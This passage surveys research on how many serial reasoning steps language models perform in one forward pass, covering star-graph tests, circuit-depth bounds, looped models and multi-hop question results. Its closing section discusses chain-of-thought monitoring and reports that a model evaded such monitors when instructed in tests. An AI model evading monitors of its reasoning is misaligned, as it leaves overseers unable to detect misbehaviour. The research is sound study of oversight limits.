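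A more basic limitation is that the model received each intermediate conclusion as text. The probes show that it can relate a given conclusion to the rest of the proof, but not that it would derive the conclusion by itself before answering. Zhong and colleagues also changed hidden states in Qwen3-4B to fit the correct proof better, which corrected some wrong answers. They did this while the model was writing out its reasoning, so the result does not show that the model searches within one forward pass.

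Other studies of pretrained models cover smaller parts of the problem. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) found heads in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models that link edges with the same starting node. This could help a search, but a search also has to follow edges from node to node. *A Implies B* (2024) traced how Gemma 2 and Mistral models write short logic proofs. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar mechanisms across several model families, but only for chains of one or two steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) asks models to name only the first node on the shortest path, so success shows that a model can choose a correct first move, but not how it searched.

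No published study appears to have traced a search over several edges through the layers of a pretrained model. The evidence for backward chaining, merged partial paths and growing sets of reachable nodes comes from small transformers trained only on search problems. Ma and Sojoudi suspect that large models instead search approximately, using rules of thumb.

Brinkmann and colleagues' swap test could help settle this. Researchers would need a pretrained model that reliably solves small trees immediately, and pairs of trees in which the same node is a given number of edges above the goal. The test would be harder to set up than in the original model, because a pretrained model has many heads in each layer and may split a node's name into several tokens.

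## Counting the serial steps in one forward pass

An eight-layer transformer trained by He and colleagues could track a state through about 110 rearrangements. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained another eight-layer transformer to find paths in graphs, but it could not learn paths of more than three edges. Part of this gap comes from differences in training, and the rest comes from researchers counting different things as steps.

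### Four counts for one problem

A claim about how many steps a model completes may refer to any of these:

- the nominal step count, which describes the obvious one-at-a-time solution
- the number of rounds in the model's own method, where operations that don't depend on one another share a round
- the number of intermediate values that a probe can read in order
- the largest nominal step count at which the model's answers still beat chance

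Suppose a model has to combine 100 rearrangements of five objects. Combining them one at a time takes 99 compositions, so the nominal step count is 99. In an associative scan, neighbouring stretches merge in pairs, and a stretch without a partner waits for the next round:

| Round | Stretches before | Compositions | Stretches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 12 | 13 |
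| 4 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The scan still performs 99 compositions, but they take only seven rounds, so seven layers are enough if each round takes one layer. A model that merged three stretches at a time would need five rounds, because 3⁵ is 243.

As in the example with eight swaps, a probe at the last position, where the model answers, would find none of the earlier orders. If the model still gives the right answer, it beats chance at 99 nominal steps, although the calculation takes only seven rounds.

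The number of nominal steps in a problem can match the number of serial steps the model takes. In the Mistral model Yu studied, the values became readable one after another until the model ran out of layers, as we would expect if each nominal step took its own round. A model can also beat chance on problems with many nominal steps while doing very little serial computation. For example, adding signed numbers solves an arithmetic chain of any length, as long as no line subtracts a variable.

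### Limits set by the number of layers

William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others derived theoretical limits on the number of rounds, rather than on the nominal count, by translating transformers into circuits, which are networks of simple operations. A transformer with a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit whose depth either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions. If some widely believed conjectures are true, an ordinary computer can efficiently solve some problems that a circuit this shallow cannot. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

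The limit is less strict if the number of layers can grow with the input. Seven rounds of a scan handle up to 128 rearrangements and eight handle up to 256, so doubling the input requires only one more layer. Merrill and Sabharwal study transformers whose depth grows at this rate in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025).

Results of this kind describe how the required depth grows, but they don't say how many steps a particular model can complete. A theorem that Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 is more explicit. It concerns a task in which a transformer with L layers must apply L functions one after another, and it guarantees failure when

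H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is the number of entries each head works with, p is the number of bits per entry, and n is the prompt length. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) applies this to Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The left side is 28 × 128 × 16, or 57,344. The right side reaches that value only when the prompt has about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, so the theorem doesn't rule out anything at realistic lengths.

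Serial work still seems to matter at those lengths. Kurtulush tested three models on mathematics problems. Their accuracy fell as the number of dependent steps rose when they had to answer directly, but stayed roughly level when they wrote out their steps. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23.1% of GSM8K school problems directly and 91.1% with written steps. The direct answers could be up to 32 tokens long, which leaves room for a little written work, so a strict single pass may reduce accuracy even more.

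### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a measure, also based on circuits, that gives a number for an individual model. Each gate in a circuit either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. The depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this size limit, a huge table with an entry for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

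*Opaque serial depth* is the largest number of serial steps between one human-readable point in a model's computation and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat tokens as readable and hidden states as unreadable. An ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is therefore the depth of one forward pass, no matter how long its chain of thought is.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but the depth of a straightforward one gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Gemma 3 1B, for example, has hidden states with 1,152 entries. To compute one entry of a matrix product, the model multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds the results. The multiplications take one level because they can all happen at the same time. The additions take 11 levels because each level halves the number of terms, and 2¹¹ is the first power of two above 1,152.

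Most layers of this model attend only to the latest 512 tokens. The depth of such a layer is made up as follows:

| Part of the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Four rescaling steps, 17 each | 68 |
| Attention | 71 |
| Feed-forward block | 28 |
| Two additions to the residual stream | 2 |
| Total | 169 |

With the input and output steps included, these are the bounds for the Gemma 3 family at maximum text length:

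| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The length of the text matters little. Doubling it adds only 8 to the bound for the smallest model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates such bounds automatically, though its results are about 28% higher than their hand calculations. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a mixture of experts, because that model also had 28 layers instead of 48, smaller hidden states and a much shorter text.

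### From thousands of operations to a few steps

These bounds are hundreds of times higher than the step counts that researchers measure in language models, mainly because the units differ. One unit of opaque serial depth is a single operation on one or two numbers. To follow an edge in a graph, the model must fetch information from another position, which takes at least one attention operation (a depth of 71 in the example above). If each edge takes a full layer, a depth of 4,490 is enough for about 26 edges.

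A model also can't use every layer for the problem. Some early layers must turn tokens into useful representations, and some late layers may only adjust the probabilities of the next word. Finally, the bound applies even to the best possible weights, which training may not find.

The number also depends on the definition. Redwood Research uses circuits whose gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so that one gate can do the work of several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' gates. It gives this rough formula for a standard transformer:

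depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17), or 1,976, less than half of the 4,490 above. By this measure, no open-source model that reasons in a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000. Such figures are useful for comparing designs only if they were calculated by the same method.

### Star graphs

Xu and colleagues used star graphs to measure what models can do in practice. A star graph has a central source node and several branches of equal length. The model receives the edges in random order, the source, and a goal at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on the way to the goal. If the source is 5, the branches are 5–8–2–9 and 5–4–7–1, and the goal is 9, the answer is 8. Nothing near the source distinguishes 8 from 4, so the model has to connect the goal to the source.

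Xu and colleagues call this a three-step problem because the goal is three edges from the source. A model that works backwards from the goal needs only two look-ups to reach the answer, from 9 to 2 and from 2 to 8, plus perhaps a third to check that 8 is next to the source. Xu and colleagues left out two-edge branches because the answer there is the goal's neighbour. Their step count may not match the number of serial steps a model takes, since a model could also join stretches of a branch in parallel, as Saparov and colleagues' models did.

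A model that guesses among k branches is right with probability 1/k. To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. They credited a model with a given number of steps if guessing had at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching its accuracy for at least one of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10). With ten branches and 100 test graphs, a model needs 26 correct answers, while guessing would give about 10.

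They trained a separate copy of each model for each branch length and branch count, and gave it only the correct first node as feedback. No copy could therefore learn short paths first and build on them. They could not train GPT-5.4, so they tested it with three solved examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Most steps above chance |
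|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 7 |

Larger models did much better on graphs with many branches, but could search only a few steps deeper. Graph size does not explain this, because GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of six edges (13 nodes) but easily solved graphs with ten branches of three edges (31 nodes).

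### How firm the ceilings are

The strict criterion can make a model look worse than it is. Without examples, GPT-5.4 was credited with five steps. At six steps, it gave 25 correct answers out of 100 with ten branches (a skill of 0.17), one short of the threshold, and scored above chance with two, three, four and five branches. Guessing would almost never produce all five results, so GPT-5.4 probably had some ability at six steps.

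The training results also seem to depend partly on luck. On five-step graphs, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four and five branches but did no better than guessing with two, three and ten. GPT-4o failed with four branches and was almost perfect with ten. Graph difficulty can't explain this pattern, and another training run might have succeeded where the first failed. The ceilings are therefore better read as the most these runs achieved than as fixed limits.

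Training usually went through two stages. A model first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which brings accuracy to 1/k. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or, in the case of the small transformer, began to memorise the training graphs. Between the two stages, a partly correct search doesn't improve accuracy, since climbing two of four edges doesn't help the model choose the right neighbour. The small transformer still did not reach four steps when given 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads, or larger hidden states.

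Models could carry out more steps than they could learn directly. Xu and colleagues trained models on five-step graphs and tested them on longer branches, and the models stayed above chance up to eight steps. The paper also reports that GPT-4o reached four steps beyond its training length, which would make nine. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. The small transformer solved six-step graphs with two branches after it learned to write out the path and then had the written steps removed one by one, but it still failed at four steps with more branches. With the path written out, the language models solved 20-step graphs after about 20 training updates.

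Qwen2.5-7B had trained on three-step graphs, and on longer branches 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct branch but too far from the source. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a search that stops too soon. The model may instead have learned to go back exactly two edges from the goal, which is all that three-step graphs require. But this can't explain the models that succeeded on longer branches than they had trained on.

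### Training on several depths at once

Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long searches, and these models reached at least 15 steps in one forward pass. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to this mixture. A model can first learn to follow two or three edges, and then it only has to repeat the same operation more times to follow a longer path.

This explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in more than the mixture. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training examples, while Xu and colleagues trained their small transformer on 100,000 graphs, repeated 500 times. Saparov and colleagues also let every position attend to the whole prompt. Isolating the effect of the mixture would require training the same model on the same number of star graphs, once with a single depth and once with several.

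Feedback on intermediate steps may matter as much as a mixture of depths. The eight-layer model from He and colleagues received the correct state at every position during training. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can reach several times more steps than the results of training on answers alone suggest.

### Whether longer problems use more layers

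If models work through a problem layer by layer, longer problems should occupy more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts found little sign of this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). The second half of a model's layers changed the residual stream much less than the first half, and skipping later layers affected the output less. They also found no evidence that models use these layers to combine partial results in multi-hop questions.

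Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, thought these measurements might have missed an effect because they were averages over all the tokens of an answer, on problems whose difficulty was hard to control. The researchers instead used short stories about families. For instance, if Ben is Anna's son and Clara is Ben's sister, the model has to complete "Clara is Anna's" with "daughter". The answer is always one word, and the chain has two to ten family relations.

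In several of the larger pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens began to show the correct answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and did poorly on the task overall. The researchers also changed one relation in a story and patched hidden states to see where its effect had spread. In longer stories, information about the relation generally left its original position in earlier layers. This suggests that models handle longer chains partly by starting in earlier layers, which measurements of the later layers would miss.

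Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they adjusted all the weights, the answers to longer chains became readable in later layers. When they adjusted only the attention weights, with a method called LoRA, answers became readable at about the same depth for every chain length. In patching experiments, however, both kinds of model used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

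The LoRA models kept their accuracy on stories with 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in training, while the fully trained models did worse. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models had already used all their layers on the training stories and had none left for longer ones. Full training also destroyed the models' general ability to write text, so they may instead have adapted too closely to the training stories.

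These results are evidence against the idea that models always use their layers in the same way, but they don't show how many serial steps the models perform. A story with ten relations may need far fewer than ten steps. The stories cover only three generations, and adding a brother or sister to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged. A model could get many answers right by adding up the generations, with −1 for each step to a child, +1 for each step to a parent and 0 for a sibling or spouse, and then reading the person's sex from the last sentence. If Kenneth's wife has a son, that son has a son, and the story then names two of the grandson's brothers in turn, the total is −2 and the answer is "grandson". A model could do this sum in parallel, as it could with the signed numbers in arithmetic chains.

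### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have published star-graph results for models newer than GPT-5.4. The closest evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from factual questions. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, instructing the models to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

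Four of the prompts show what happens as a chain gets longer. In each, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person a city's airport is named after. When the prompt names the city, the model has to find the inventor, count the letters and find the element. In the longer versions, it first has to work out the city from a river, the river from a town, and the town from a person born there.

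| Starting point | Look-ups | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. This is an informal test. Each row is one question asked 20 or 50 times, so the percentages measure how reliably a model answers that question, not how many such questions it can solve. Astra may also associate the river directly with the airport's name, which would let it skip a look-up. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and Astra's accuracy fell with each added look-up in this series, as we would expect if the look-ups depend on one another.

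Recalling facts makes each hop harder. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the source of the Gemini 3 Pro results in the first section, reports that every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better when the prompt contained tables of the facts needed for each hop. When the problem and tables were repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. A count based on factual questions can therefore underestimate how many look-ups a model can do in a row.

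Extra tokens help too, even when they contain no information. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34% when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. The extra tokens don't add layers, so they can't lengthen the longest chain of operations in a pass. They may let the model try several look-ups in parallel or store partial results, and so beat chance on questions with more hops.

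Other researchers measure the same ability by how long tasks take people. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time without written steps, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which leaves few tasks hard enough to find its limit. The estimate can't be converted into a number of serial steps, since a half-hour task may consist of many parts that a model can process in parallel.

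### Models that feed hidden states back

A count for one forward pass assumes that the model runs through its layers once and then produces a readable token. A looped transformer instead runs the same layers several times before each token, which multiplies its opaque serial depth by the number of loops. Sixty layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 layers run once, so a model that loops only a few times isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary large one.

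Coconut, a method from Meta, feeds the final hidden state back into the first layer instead of turning it into a word. Redwood Research points out that 1,000 such steps give 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over several rounds and passes both words and continuous vectors from each round to the next. For models like these, researchers have to count all the steps between readable outputs, including every round. Text diffusion models that pass on only words, such as LLaDA, do not have this extra depth.

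Kimi-K3 normally carries a hidden state from token to token, but a parallel calculation can give the same result in far fewer serial steps. Redwood Research therefore assigns it only moderately more depth than a standard transformer with the same number of layers.

GPT-6 Astra may be a looped model, in which case its results do not come from a single run through a stack of layers. Subramani treats it as looped, and the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* refers to OpenAI's use of recurrent depth. Subramani also reports that Astra's depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the extra depth alone is unlikely to explain why Astra does so much better than earlier models, though a loop might help by letting the model retrieve facts stored in early layers a second time.

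### Reading a model's reasoning from its text

AI companies look for signs of misbehaviour in what their models write before answering. This works best on tasks a model can't do in its hidden states, because the model then has to write down at least some of the steps. Xu and colleagues see their low ceilings as support for this monitoring. The support is limited, because other training methods produce much higher step counts on similar problems, and a harmful decision may need only a few steps.

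OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could evade monitors of its chain of thought when instructed to in tests. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. More tasks fall into that group as models learn to complete more steps before writing anything.
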